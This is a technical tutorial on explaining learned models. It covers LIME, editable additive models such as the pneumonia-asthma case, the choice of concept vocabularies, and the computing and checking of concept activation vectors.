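# Adding and removing concepts in explanations of learned models, and carrying a user's corrections back to the model

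## What a user of an explanation may want to change

A learned model is a computer program whose internal numbers have been adjusted by a training procedure until its outputs fit a set of examples. The most accurate learned models for images, text and sound are deep neural networks. These can have billions of internal numbers, and no person can follow how the numbers combine into one answer, so such a network is called an inscrutable model. A common way to explain an inscrutable model is to build a second, much simpler model that approximates its behaviour, called the explanatory model, and show people that instead. The explanatory model's vocabulary is the set of features or concepts it uses, such as the words of an email, the regions of a photograph, or a property that people can name, like "striped".

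People who read an explanation often want to change something in it. A radiologist may want it to include a term she uses every day, and a loan officer may object to a term it already includes. Sometimes rewording the explanation is enough. At other times they have spotted a mistake and want the inscrutable model to stop making it, and rewording the explanation won't correct the model.

### Inside the inscrutable model

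A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights learned in training, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. The list of numbers a layer produces for a given input is that layer's activation.

The last layer outputs an unbounded score for each class, called a logit, and a fixed formula converts logits into probabilities. With two classes, a single logit $s$ is enough, and the probability is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A logit of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and −1 gives 27%.

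The gradient of an output is the list of rates at which that output changes when each number feeding into it changes slightly. Training uses gradients to determine whether to increase or decrease each weight. The same calculation can also measure how sensitive the output is to each part of an input or an activation.

A linear classifier is far simpler. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds the products, and chooses the class based on whether the sum passes a threshold. Linear models are popular as explanatory models because each feature's weight shows its effect.

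Weld and Bansal (2018) point out in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* that a model can be inscrutable for two reasons. A company may offer it as an online service, so that outsiders see only inputs and outputs, or the owner may have all the weights and still be unable to interpret them. This distinction matters for corrections because people can adjust the weights only if they have access to them.

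### How LIME builds an explanatory model

The best-known recipe for an explanatory model is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. LIME explains one prediction at a time and treats the inscrutable model as a sealed box. It works like this:

1. Rewrite the input in the chosen vocabulary, as a row of ones and zeros. For a text, each position stands for a word, and 1 means the word is present. For a photograph, each position stands for a patch of similar neighbouring pixels.
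2. Produce thousands of variants by switching random ones to zero, that is, by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the inscrutable model on every variant and record the probability it gives to the class in question.
4. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original input.
5. Fit a linear model to these records, allowing it only a handful of non-zero weights (ten, say) so that a person can take it in.

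In symbols, with $f$ for the inscrutable model, $g$ for the explanatory one, $z$ for a variant, $z'$ for its row of ones and zeros and $\pi_x(z)$ for its closeness to the original input $x$, the fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

The value of that sum after fitting measures fidelity, which is how closely the explanatory model's outputs match those of the inscrutable one. LIME aims for fidelity only near the input, and its linear formula may match the inscrutable model very poorly far from there.

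In an example with invented numbers, a classifier sorts newsgroup posts into "Atheism" and "Christianity", and one post contains the words "Posting" and "evidence". The classifier gives Atheism a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.40 without "Posting", 0.80 without "evidence" and 0.40 without either. If all four variants count equally, the best linear fit is 0.375, plus 0.45 if "Posting" is present, plus 0.05 if "evidence" is present. It misses each of the four outputs by 0.025, so its fidelity is good. The resulting explanation attributes the prediction mostly to "Posting" and slightly to "evidence".

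Ribeiro and colleagues found roughly this in a real classifier for this task. It scored 94% on held-out posts, but it relied on words like "Posting", which comes from the message headers and has nothing to do with religion. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the Atheism group.

Every step involves a choice, and the choice of vocabulary determines what the explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A list of present and absent image patches can't explain that label, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. A user who wants the explanation to mention sepia has to add a term for it.

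A user may also want to change the scale of the target, though this is a smaller choice. LIME fits probabilities, but a linear formula can return impossible ones, such as 1.3 or −0.2. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) suggests either fitting the logits or squeezing the explanatory model's output into the range from 0 to 1. Both avoid impossible probabilities, but a weight of 0.45 then no longer means "45 percentage points".

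### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

Some models need no separate explanation because people can read them directly. They are easy to edit, and the standard example comes from medicine.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. But another method, which learned readable rules, produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

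The pattern was real, because hospitals considered asthmatics with pneumonia at such high risk that they usually sent them straight to intensive care, which brought their death rate below that of other patients. An admission tool that followed the rule would have sent these patients home without that care. The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, and the project chose logistic regression instead. The team knew several ways to remove the asthma effect from a neural network, such as dropping the feature or retraining without asthmatics, but it could not tell how many similar patterns had gone unnoticed.

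Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, 46 features and 1,542 deaths. They fitted a generalised additive model with pairwise terms, which computes a patient's logit as a sum:

$$s = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a baseline, each $f_j$ is a curve that a doctor can look at (such as risk against age or temperature), and each $f_{ij}$ is a heat map for two features together. The pneumonia model had 56 terms. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of random forests (large collections of decision trees) and the 0.843 of logistic regression. Asthma was second on the list of terms, and it lowered the predicted risk.

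An expert can repair this in a minute, by setting the asthma term to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. For example, a patient whose other terms cancel out has a logit of about −2.2 before the asthma term is added, which is the baseline 10% risk of death. If the asthma term is −0.5 (an invented figure), her logit is −2.7 and her risk is 6.3%. Setting the term to zero returns her risk to 10%, and redrawing it to +0.5 raises her risk to 15.5%. Because Caruana and colleagues centre every term to average zero over the training patients, deleting one leaves the average score unchanged.

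The edit takes effect with the next patient, because the 56 terms are the whole model and the expert does not have to update a separate one.

If asthma also occurs in a pairwise term, it can still affect predictions through that term after its single curve is set to zero. The documentation for InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, software for fitting models of this family, describes one command that removes chosen terms and another that removes a feature along with every term that uses it.

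Weld and Bansal suggest instead adding a feature that records whether a lung specialist has seen the patient recently, and retraining. They expect the new feature to account for the effect of good care, so that asthma by itself would raise the predicted risk, but they report no experiment. Their expectation looks optimistic, because much of the protective care came after the patient reached the hospital, and a record of earlier appointments captures that only indirectly. Retraining also affects more than the asthma term. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features changes the curves of other, correlated features. InterpretML similarly advises forcing a curve to run in one direction after fitting, because during fitting the algorithm may compensate through a correlated feature and so hide the problem. In the pneumonia model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain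 also lowered the predicted risk, so they might have compensated in this way.

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), a team that included a physician, later made the direct edit. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, they built an editor for additive models, loaded the pneumonia data and removed the asthma effect, so that the model gave asthmatics an average risk. They call the edit conservative because one could argue for a risk above average, and they say further experiments are needed to settle the question. They also raised the risk for patients over 100, whom the model had rated about as safe as people thirty years younger. Overall accuracy fell by 0.0004, and the predictions for two of the 28 affected patients in the sample changed from correct to wrong.

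A medically sound correction can look harmful when judged by a small loss like this one, because the test data come from the same hospitals as the training data and carry the same patterns. Whether an edit is a correction at all depends on how the model will be used. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), a set of lecture slides, calls the unedited model a good one for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the care they actually get. The model needs repair only if someone wants to use it to decide on that care. Practitioners also disagree about editing models by hand. Of seven data scientists who tried Wang and colleagues' editor, one thought it more objective to retrain the model until the expected pattern appeared, and another worried that anyone could now draw in whatever relationship they liked.

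### What Weld and Bansal wanted users to be able to do

Additive models do well with dozens of meaningful features, and Caruana and colleagues got one to work with thousands. For raw pixels or text they fall well behind neural networks, and the user is back to reading an explanatory model. Weld and Bansal argue that one fixed explanation will rarely satisfy such a user, and that explaining should work like a conversation. After a first explanation, they want people to be able to:

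- change the alternative under comparison ("why not class C?");
- ask for more detail, perhaps only for some kinds of case;
- ask for the reasons behind a decision, which the system might answer with the training examples that influenced it most;
- ask for the smallest change to certain features that would alter the output;
- change the vocabulary, by adding or removing a feature of the explanatory model;
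- alter the input and watch both the prediction and the explanation;
- adjust the model itself.

They name three sources for a new feature: a predefined set, machine teaching (a person supplies examples, labels and features), or a concept activation vector (a direction in a layer's activations that stands for a concept). They cover this in one line and give no procedure or test.

As the last item on the list, they would like a user to be able to edit the explanatory model, much as the doctor edits the asthma curve, and have the edit carry over to the inscrutable model. They doubt that a general method exists, because the step from the complex model to the simple one "is not invertible in general", but they expect methods for particular kinds of model.

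This is a research agenda with no working system behind it. Its illustration is an imagined dialogue about a classifier that tells dogs from fish. The user gets a correct answer, "fish", asks for a LIME explanation, and suspects that the classifier is relying on the background. She asks for the influential training images, then erases the background and submits the picture again. All of these steps inspect the classifier, and the dialogue stops before she adds a term or corrects anything.

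### Two requests that sound alike

A user who asks to remove a word from an explanation may want the explanation put in other terms, or may want the model to behave differently. With an additive model the difference is hard to see, because deleting the asthma term changes both the explanation and the predictions. People who have worked with such models may well expect the same from LIME.

Removing a word from the explanation does not change the classifier. If the user strikes "Posting" from the vocabulary in the invented newsgroup example, LIME fits again with "evidence" alone. The best formula is now 0.60, plus 0.05 if "evidence" is present, which gives 0.65 for the full post. The classifier still returns 0.90 because of "Posting". The explanatory model has only become less faithful, since it used to miss by 0.025 and now misses by 0.20 to 0.25. A user who wanted the classifier to ignore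 the header is worse off than when she started, because the explanation no longer lists the word that she could have used to find the fault.

The effect of adding a term also depends on whether the explanation is separate from the model. If a hospital adds a feature for recent specialist care to its explanation of a neural network, doctors may learn whether the network's output is associated with such care, but the network's estimate for each asthmatic patient does not change. In the additive model, the same feature becomes part of the model itself, and retraining can change every patient's estimated risk.

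Ribeiro and colleagues ran one experiment on each side of this distinction. In the first, explanations changed what students thought of a classifier without changing the classifier itself. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 suspected that it relied on the snow. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 named the snow.

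In the second experiment, people recruited online, with no training in machine learning, read LIME explanations of the newsgroup classifier and marked words that it ought not to use. This time the researchers deleted the marked words from the training data and trained new classifiers, over three rounds that took each person about 3.6 minutes. The original classifier was 94% accurate on the newsgroup posts but only 57.3% accurate on a fresh collection of web pages about the same two subjects, and the retrained classifiers did better on those pages. Retraining was a simple way to apply the corrections because the words in the explanation were also the classifier's inputs. When the unwanted concept is "snowy background" and the inputs are pixels, there is no corresponding input to delete.

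A designer can find out whether a user wants to change the explanation or the inscrutable model it describes by asking whether the user would still object if the explanation were perfectly accurate. If so, the user objects to the model, and after any change the designer should check the model's output on the cases that bothered the user.

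## Choosing the starting vocabulary

Before a user can add or remove a term, someone has to pick the terms for the first explanation. A designer can take them from the input, from a collection of labelled pictures, from a list that an expert or a language model writes, or from the learned model's activations. Written lists are easy to read, but their terms may match nothing in the model. Terms extracted from the activations fit the model more closely, but someone has to work out what they mean.

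### Segments, labelled pictures and written lists

The image patches that LIME uses take almost no effort to produce, because software finds them. But each patch belongs to one photograph, so a user may learn that the lower left corner mattered without learning what in that corner mattered. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that labelled an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". A heat map of the important pixels did not explain the mistake, but two concepts did: "dirt", and "ski pants", which people often wear to shovel snow.

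Collections of labelled pictures supply general terms for describing photographs. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best known collection, Broden, which combines five existing datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, object parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, and for most of them it records which pixels show the concept.

Network Dissection uses these outlines to name the single units of a layer. For each unit, it marks where in the pictures the activation is in its top 0.5%, and compares the marked area with the outlines of every concept. The score is the total area of overlap across the dataset divided by the total area that either one covers. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since if the marked area and the outlines of lamps each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of 8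 pixels is enough. Bau and colleagues asked people to judge the names. In the last of one network's five convolutional layers, the judges accepted 71% of them, compared with 91% of names that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37%, compared with 82%.

This vocabulary is expensive to extend because the method needs pixel-level outlines, as *CoSy* (2024) points out, and the method can only give names that the dataset contains. Bau and colleagues concede that a unit scores badly if its concept is missing from Broden. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reports that only about a quarter of the concepts in Broden match any unit, and that a match does not show that removing the unit would affect how the network handles the concept.

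An expert can write a list of concepts in the user's own language. For melanoma, a clinician might suggest "clustered brown dots" and "variegated pigmentation", an example from MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026). But the list describes how clinicians decide, and the network may classify lesions differently. A language model can write hundreds of terms in a minute, but there is less reason to trust each one. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that such lists for skin lesions included "warm to the touch" and "medical report", though photographs can't show warmth and the dataset contains no reports. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) attributes poor terms to the fact that people and language models usually write these lists without consulting the training data or the network.

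A bad list of concepts can also score well. De Santis and colleagues tested a method that has a language model write concepts for each class and then looks for each concept only in pictures of that class. When they replaced the concepts for bird species with random phrases such as "bird pizza", the classifier came close to the original network's accuracy with one or two phrases per prediction. This happened because each phrase could occur with only one species and therefore identified it.

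### ACE, step by step

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced a procedure called ACE that finds the concepts for one class at a time. They applied it to Inception-V3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. For the class "police van" it runs like this:

1. Take 50 training photographs of police vans.
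2. Cut each photograph into patches three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, so that some patches show whole objects, some show parts and some only texture. This yields about 7,250 patches.
3. Bring each patch to the size that the network accepts, with grey padding, then run it through the network and record the activation at a late layer.
4. Group the activations into 25 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that moves 25 centres around until each sits at the average of the points nearest to it.
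5. In each cluster keep the 40 patches closest to the centre.
6. Discard uncommon clusters. A cluster stays if its patches come from more than half of the photographs, or if they come from more than a quarter and number more than 50, or if they number more than 100. (These must be the counts before step 5, which leaves no cluster with more than 40.)
7. Rank the remaining clusters by TCAV score, the share of the class's photographs for which a small step towards the concept raises the score for "police van".

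The police logo and the van's tyres came out as important, but the asphalt did not, although it appears in nearly every photograph. For basketball, the players' jerseys ranked first, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48. This is the best argument for extraction, since a person listing concepts for "basketball" would probably start with the ball and might never think of jerseys.

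ACE returns groups of patches without names. People agree that the patches in a group belong together, but agree much less on what to call them. Thirty people who looked for the odd one out among six patches found it 99% of the time, slightly more often than with hand-labelled concepts (97%). When they described a concept in one word, only 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym.

The vocabulary also depends on the number of clusters. Ghorbani and colleagues made 25, while *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, makes 10 by default and lets the user change the number. With finer clusters, ACE can return near-duplicates, as it did for one class when it listed wavy, calm and shiny sea separately. Fel and colleagues object that each patch can belong to only one cluster, and that the padding may distort the activations.

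### Matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders

CRAFT, the method of Fel and colleagues, avoids both problems. It uses plain rectangular crops, and it describes each crop as a sum of several concepts. If the rows of $A$ are the activations of the crops, CRAFT looks for two smaller matrices with no negative entries that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - UW^{\top}\rVert^2 .$$

The columns of $W$ are the concepts, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop. For example, if "saw blade" is $(2,1,0)$ and "jeans" is $(0,0,1)$, a crop with activation $(4,2,1)$ contains two units of saw blade and one of jeans. Because no entry of $U$ or $W$ is negative, concepts cannot cancel each other out. When a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorises their activations from an earlier layer, where the network has not yet merged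 the concepts in the mixture.

Fel and colleagues tested whether these concepts help people predict a network's output on new pictures. For a network that distinguished huskies from wolves, people who had studied CRAFT's explanations were 1.53 times as accurate as people who had trained without explanations, and those who had studied ACE's were 1.15 times as accurate. For two species of fox, the ratios were 0.87 for CRAFT and 0.78 for ACE, so people did better without explanations.

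A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation $a$ from another list of numbers $h$, nearly all of them zero. Training minimises the error of the rebuilt activation $\hat a$ plus a penalty on the size of $h$:

$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1 .$$

Ideally, each number in $h$ responds to one concept. De Santis and colleagues, whose work MIT reported in March 2026, start from these numbers and discard the ones that hardly ever respond. GPT-4.1, a multimodal language model, then names each remaining number from ten pictures that activate it strongly and ten that don't. Because each name is a guess, GPT-4.1 also labels the named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 pictures. These labels are the training data for a concept bottleneck model, which predicts the concepts and computes the class from them.

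| Pictures | Concepts | Original network | Concept model | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 278 | 76.67% | 73.70% | 69.12% |
| 7 kinds of skin lesion | 73 | 79.37% | 72.75% | 64.55% |
| ImageNet | 2,648 | 76.15% | 72.18% | 62.20% |

These accuracies hold when five concepts account, on average, for at least 95% of the contributions to a class's score. MIT describes this as a limit of five concepts per prediction, which is stricter than the paper's average. The accuracies measure agreement with the correct labels rather than fidelity to the original network, so the concept model and the original network may classify different pictures correctly.

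Naming and marking cost about 16 cents per concept, or some $420 for ImageNet, which is cheap, but the marks are not very good. On the bird pictures, GPT-4.1's marks matched human labels 69% of the time when it marked 25 pictures at once and 74% when it marked them one at a time. Marking one at a time would raise the cost of marking for ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. Some of the disagreement comes from errors in the human labels, which were made by single non-expert workers. De Santis and colleagues also repeated the random-phrase test on their own method. The real concepts beat random ones when three to five concepts explained a prediction, but the random ones did about as well at ten or more. Accuracy with that many concepts is therefore no evidence that the names mean anything.

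Designers often filter an extracted vocabulary before anyone sees it. *Concepts from Representations* has a language model give low scores to concepts that describe the background, because a classifier should not rely on them. This makes sense when building a new classifier, but it can hide faults when explaining an existing one. For example, one network used snow in the background to distinguish wolves from huskies, and this filter would have removed "snow" from the explanation.

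### How to tell that a vocabulary is too small

A vocabulary that lacks a needed concept usually leads to low fidelity, but so can a formula that is too simple. A surer sign of a missing concept is a pair of inputs with the same description and very different outputs. Any formula in that vocabulary gives both inputs the same result, so only a new term will help.

In an invented example, a network returns a probability of 0.9 for "wolf" on 50 photographs with snow and 0.1 on 50 without. The explanatory model has one term, "pointed ears", which applies to every animal in the set, so its best prediction is 0.5 for every photograph, with an average squared error of 0.16.

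The user proposes two new terms, "pine trees" and "snow". Pine trees appear in 40 of the snowy photographs and 10 of the others. With "pine trees" in the vocabulary, the best formula returns 0.74 for photographs with pine trees and 0.26 for those without, and the error falls by 36%, to 0.102. With "snow" instead, the error falls to zero, so adding "pine trees" afterwards can't reduce it further.

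So the designer should measure how much a term adds to the terms already there, using photographs kept out of the fitting, because an extra term can never increase the error on the fitted ones. Even then, a gain in fidelity shows only that the term correlates with the output, not that the network uses it. For example, "pine trees" on its own removed a third of the error, though this network ignores trees.

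Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score that depends less on the choice of formula. They split the network $f$ at one layer and call everything after that layer $h$. For each part of an input $x$, they measure how closely the activation points along each concept's direction and set the low values to zero, which gives the concept scores $v_c(x)$. Then they train a small network $g$ to turn those scores back into an activation and feed the result to $h$, which they leave unchanged. The completeness score of the concepts $c_1,\dots,c_m$ is

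$$\eta_f(c_1,\dots,c_m)=\frac{\sup_g P\left[y=\arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\right]-a_r}{P\left[y=\arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\right]-a_r}.$$

The numerator is the best accuracy achievable from the concept scores alone, minus $a_r$, the accuracy of random guessing. The denominator is the network's own accuracy minus $a_r$. If accuracy is 90% for the network, 50% for guessing and 60% for the concepts, completeness is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25, so the vocabulary accounts for only a quarter of the network's improvement over guessing. For a film-review classifier with 90% accuracy, Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97, which means that predicting from those concepts alone lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point.

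Because $g$ can learn curved relationships, high completeness together with low fidelity suggests that the terms are adequate and the formula is too simple. But adding one term at a time can still mislead. Yeh and colleagues describe a model that outputs yes when exactly one of two independent concepts is present. Either concept alone predicts the output no better than guessing, so each has a completeness of 0, while the pair has a completeness of 1. Their remedy, ConceptSHAP, averages the completeness a concept adds to every possible set of the other concepts, which gives each of these two a score of 0.5.

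A vocabulary can be complete and still be too large. De Santis and colleagues cite studies in which random words preserved a network's accuracy once the vocabulary had about half as many words as the activation had numbers. With that many terms, a formula can reconstruct the activation regardless of what the terms mean.

### The same network explained with two datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same network twice with the same method, changing only the labelled pictures. The network sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene. One explanation used ADE20k and the other used Pascal, both of which are parts of Broden.

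With ADE20k, the main concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. Of 123 units named by Network Dissection, 60 got very different names with the two datasets, including one that was labelled pool table with ADE20k and horse with Pascal. For 32 concepts, concept activation vectors computed from each dataset separated pictures with the concept from pictures without it quite well. Yet the two vectors for the same concept were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1 (identical directions would score 1).

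Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the datasets differ too much in what they depict. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but 0.5% of the ADE20k pictures. They advise choosing pictures that resemble the network's training data, but acknowledge that few labelled datasets exist. A designer who has two can at least generate an explanation with each and distrust any concept that appears in only one.

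They then tested whether the concepts are easier to learn than the classes they explain, as they should be if a network recognises a bathroom by first recognising a toilet. They scored simple detectors for each concept by average precision, adjusted for how common the concept is. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts, against 37.5% for the scenes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its main concepts scored lower, from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door".

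Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn. This rule may be too strict, because several weak clues can add up to a confident answer, and poor labels can make a concept look hard to learn even if the network detects it well. Still, if a detector can hardly find screen doors in the network's activations, "screen door" is a doubtful reason for the network's answer.

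### How many terms people can use

The same researchers asked 125 people recruited online to mark which concepts were present in a photograph and then guess which of four classes the network had predicted. A comparison group saw example pictures instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
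| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that explanations with more concepts took people longer to use and led to more oversights, without improving their guesses. When people chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, knowing how often each was correct, 82% wanted 8, 16 or 32, and 6% wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues set an upper limit of 32, based mostly on these stated preferences, and note that a developer looking for a fault might accept more.

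The whole vocabulary can be much larger than the set of concepts a person has to read at one time. The ImageNet model of De Santis and colleagues has 2,648 concepts, but only about five matter to a typical class score. A user checking the vocabulary for a bad term still has to read all 2,648.

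## Adding a concept from examples: how a concept activation vector is computed

A user may want a term that no ready-made list contains. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed letting users define such a term with examples. A program turns the examples into a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in one layer's activations. This doesn't require retraining the network, and the examples can come from outside its training data.

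Suppose a user wants to add "striped" to the explanation of a network that recognises animals. The procedure is:

1. Collect probe examples: some photographs of striped things and some without stripes, usually random ones. Set part of each group aside.
2. Choose a layer of the network.
3. Run the remaining photographs through the network and record the activation at that layer. An image network often produces a grid with several numbers at each position, which the program writes out as one long list.
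4. Fit a linear classifier that separates the striped activations from the others.
5. Take the normal to its boundary, which is the direction at right angles to the surface where the classifier is undecided. The classifier's weights give this direction, and dividing them by their length gives a vector of length 1.
6. Check the classifier's accuracy on the photographs set aside.
7. Sort some unseen photographs by the similarity of their activations to the vector, and look at both ends of the list.

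The classifier computes $w \cdot a + b$ from an activation $a$ and labels it "striped" if the result is positive. The concept activation vector is $v = w/\lVert w\rVert$, and the cosine similarity in the last step is $(a \cdot v)/\lVert a\rVert$.

The explanatory model can use either the classifier's output or the similarity as a new feature that scores each input for "striped". TCAV instead tests whether the network's output responds to the concept.

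### Choosing the examples and the layer

Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 images from a search engine in some tests. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) tried different numbers of images on three image networks and recommend at least 60 per concept, because accuracy stayed high above that number. They took their concepts from Broden, the collection of labelled pictures, and mostly tested textures. A concept whose examples look less alike may need more images.

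Random photographs are the easiest negatives to get, and a few striped ones among them do little harm. If a tenth of them are striped in the same way as the user's examples, the average of the negatives moves a tenth of the way towards the average striped activation, so the line between the two averages gets shorter but keeps its direction.

Random negatives can work better than hand-picked ones. Schmalwasser and colleagues computed vectors for findings in chest X-rays, using images whose radiology reports ruled out the finding as negatives. They expected this to help, but with all three methods they used, the vectors were less accurate than those computed with random images. They suspect a problem with the sample. Radiologists may mostly rule out a finding when the image gives some reason to suspect it, which would make the negatives resemble the positives.

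Backgrounds cause a different problem, since the vector for "striped fur" can also reflect the grass behind the animal. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) cuts the concept out of each picture and uses cut-outs of other concepts as negative examples. In a convolutional network, it carries the concept's outline through the layers and keeps only the activations inside that outline. This avoids filling the rest of the picture with a plain colour, which would create artificial edges.

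The best layer depends on the concept. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, advise looking for colours and edges in early layers, and for more abstract concepts, such as a sticking plaster on skin, closer to the output. Schmalwasser and colleagues tracked Broden's textures while training ResNet-50, a common image network, from scratch, and found that its early and middle layers were more likely to learn textures than its late ones. When they ranked the textures by the accuracy of their vectors over all of training, "wave" came first in the first of four blocks of layers but 32nd in the last, while "lined" ranked near the top in every block.

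A designer can therefore compute the vector at several layers and keep the one with the best held-out accuracy. Picking the best of several makes that accuracy look too good, so the designer should check it on a fresh set of photographs.

### Contrasting two related concepts

Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have similar vectors because both differ from random photographs in many of the same ways. In an invented example, the average activation is $(0,0)$ for random photographs, $(3,1)$ for striped ones and $(3,-1)$ for dotted ones. If each vector runs from the average negative to the average positive, the vectors for "striped" and "dotted" have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The average striped photograph scores 3.2 along the "striped" vector, but the average dotted one scores 2.5, because any pattern raises the first coordinate.

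Kim and colleagues address this problem with a relative CAV, which uses the other concept's examples as the negatives. With dotted photographs as negatives, the vector points along $(0,1)$, and the scores become +1 for striped and −1 for dotted. They distinguish dotted, striped and meshed textures by taking one group as positives and combining the other two as negatives.

A relative vector can't show whether a photograph has a pattern at all. The average random photograph scores 0, halfway between stripes and dots. A step along the vector means more stripes and fewer dots, so a change in the network's output could come from either. The relative vector suits a user who asks why the network classified a photograph as a zebra and not a leopard. Random negatives are better for adding "striped" as a term in its own right.

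### Checking the vector

The held-out photographs are essential because a layer has far more numbers than the user has examples. An activation in ResNet-50's last convolutional layer has 100,352 numbers, so a linear classifier can almost always separate 120 photographs into any two groups without error, even groups chosen at random. Kim and colleagues warn that a random set of images also yields a vector. The classifier behind such a vector would be right only about half the time on new photographs.

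A classifier can also score above 50% by chance. With 60 held-out photographs, half of them striped, guessing scores between about 37% and 63% in 95 cases out of 100, so an accuracy of 60% is weak evidence. The groups should be of similar size, because accuracy misleads when one is much larger, as Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) note in *α-TCAV*. With 30 striped photographs and 970 others, a classifier that labels every photograph "not striped" is 97% accurate.

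Schmalwasser and colleagues take low accuracy as a sign that the network has not learned the concept well enough. Poor examples, the wrong layer, or a concept that does not lie along a single direction can also cause low accuracy.

High accuracy doesn't prove that the vector represents the concept the user intended. If every striped photograph shows fabric, the held-out ones do too, so a vector for "fabric" passes the test. Sorting photographs from another source may reveal the mistake. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes. When they sorted neckties by a vector for "model women", the top three all showed women wearing ties. These examples are hand-picked, but they show how a vector can carry associations beyond the concept it is named after.

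Elisha and colleagues quantify this check as the average cosine similarity between the vector and the activations of test cut-outs that contain the concept. A designer should compute the same average for cut-outs without the concept, because a vector that is similar to every activation would also score well.

### Why the classifier's normal can miss the concept's direction

The direction that best separates two groups can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Pahde and colleagues showed this with two-dimensional simulations and a proof. Suppose that a layer produces two numbers, and that stripes raise the first by 1 on average and leave the second alone. The concept's own direction is $\delta = (1,0)$. Both numbers also vary for other reasons, such as lighting, with a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.8. If the variation follows a normal distribution,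 the best linear classifier has the weights

$$w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta=\frac{1}{1-0.8^2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.8\\-0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.78\\-2.22\end{pmatrix},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the table of variances and covariances. This vector points about 39 degrees away from the concept's direction.

The second number alone carries no information about stripes. But it rises and falls with the lighting, as the first number does, so subtracting 0.8 times the second number from the first cancels much of the lighting's effect. The standard deviation within each group falls from 1 to 0.6, while the gap between the groups stays at 1. With groups of equal size, the classifier is right 80% of the time, compared with 69% for one that uses only the first number.

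The weights are therefore good for recognising stripes, but they do not point in the direction in which stripes change the activation. Suppose the score for "zebra" equals the second number. Adding stripes does not change that score, yet a step of length 1 along the classifier's vector lowers it by 0.62. A user who relied on this vector would wrongly conclude that stripes lower the network's score for "zebra".

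Differences in scale between the numbers in an activation can also turn the vector away from the concept's direction. Pahde and colleagues prove that if one number in every activation becomes ten times as large, ordinary logistic regression makes its weight a tenth as large. If the concept's direction and the weights were both $(1,1)$ before, the direction becomes $(10,1)$ and the weights become $(0.1,1)$, which are 79 degrees apart. Bringing all the numbers to a common scale before fitting prevents this, but Pahde and colleagues say people commonly omit that step.

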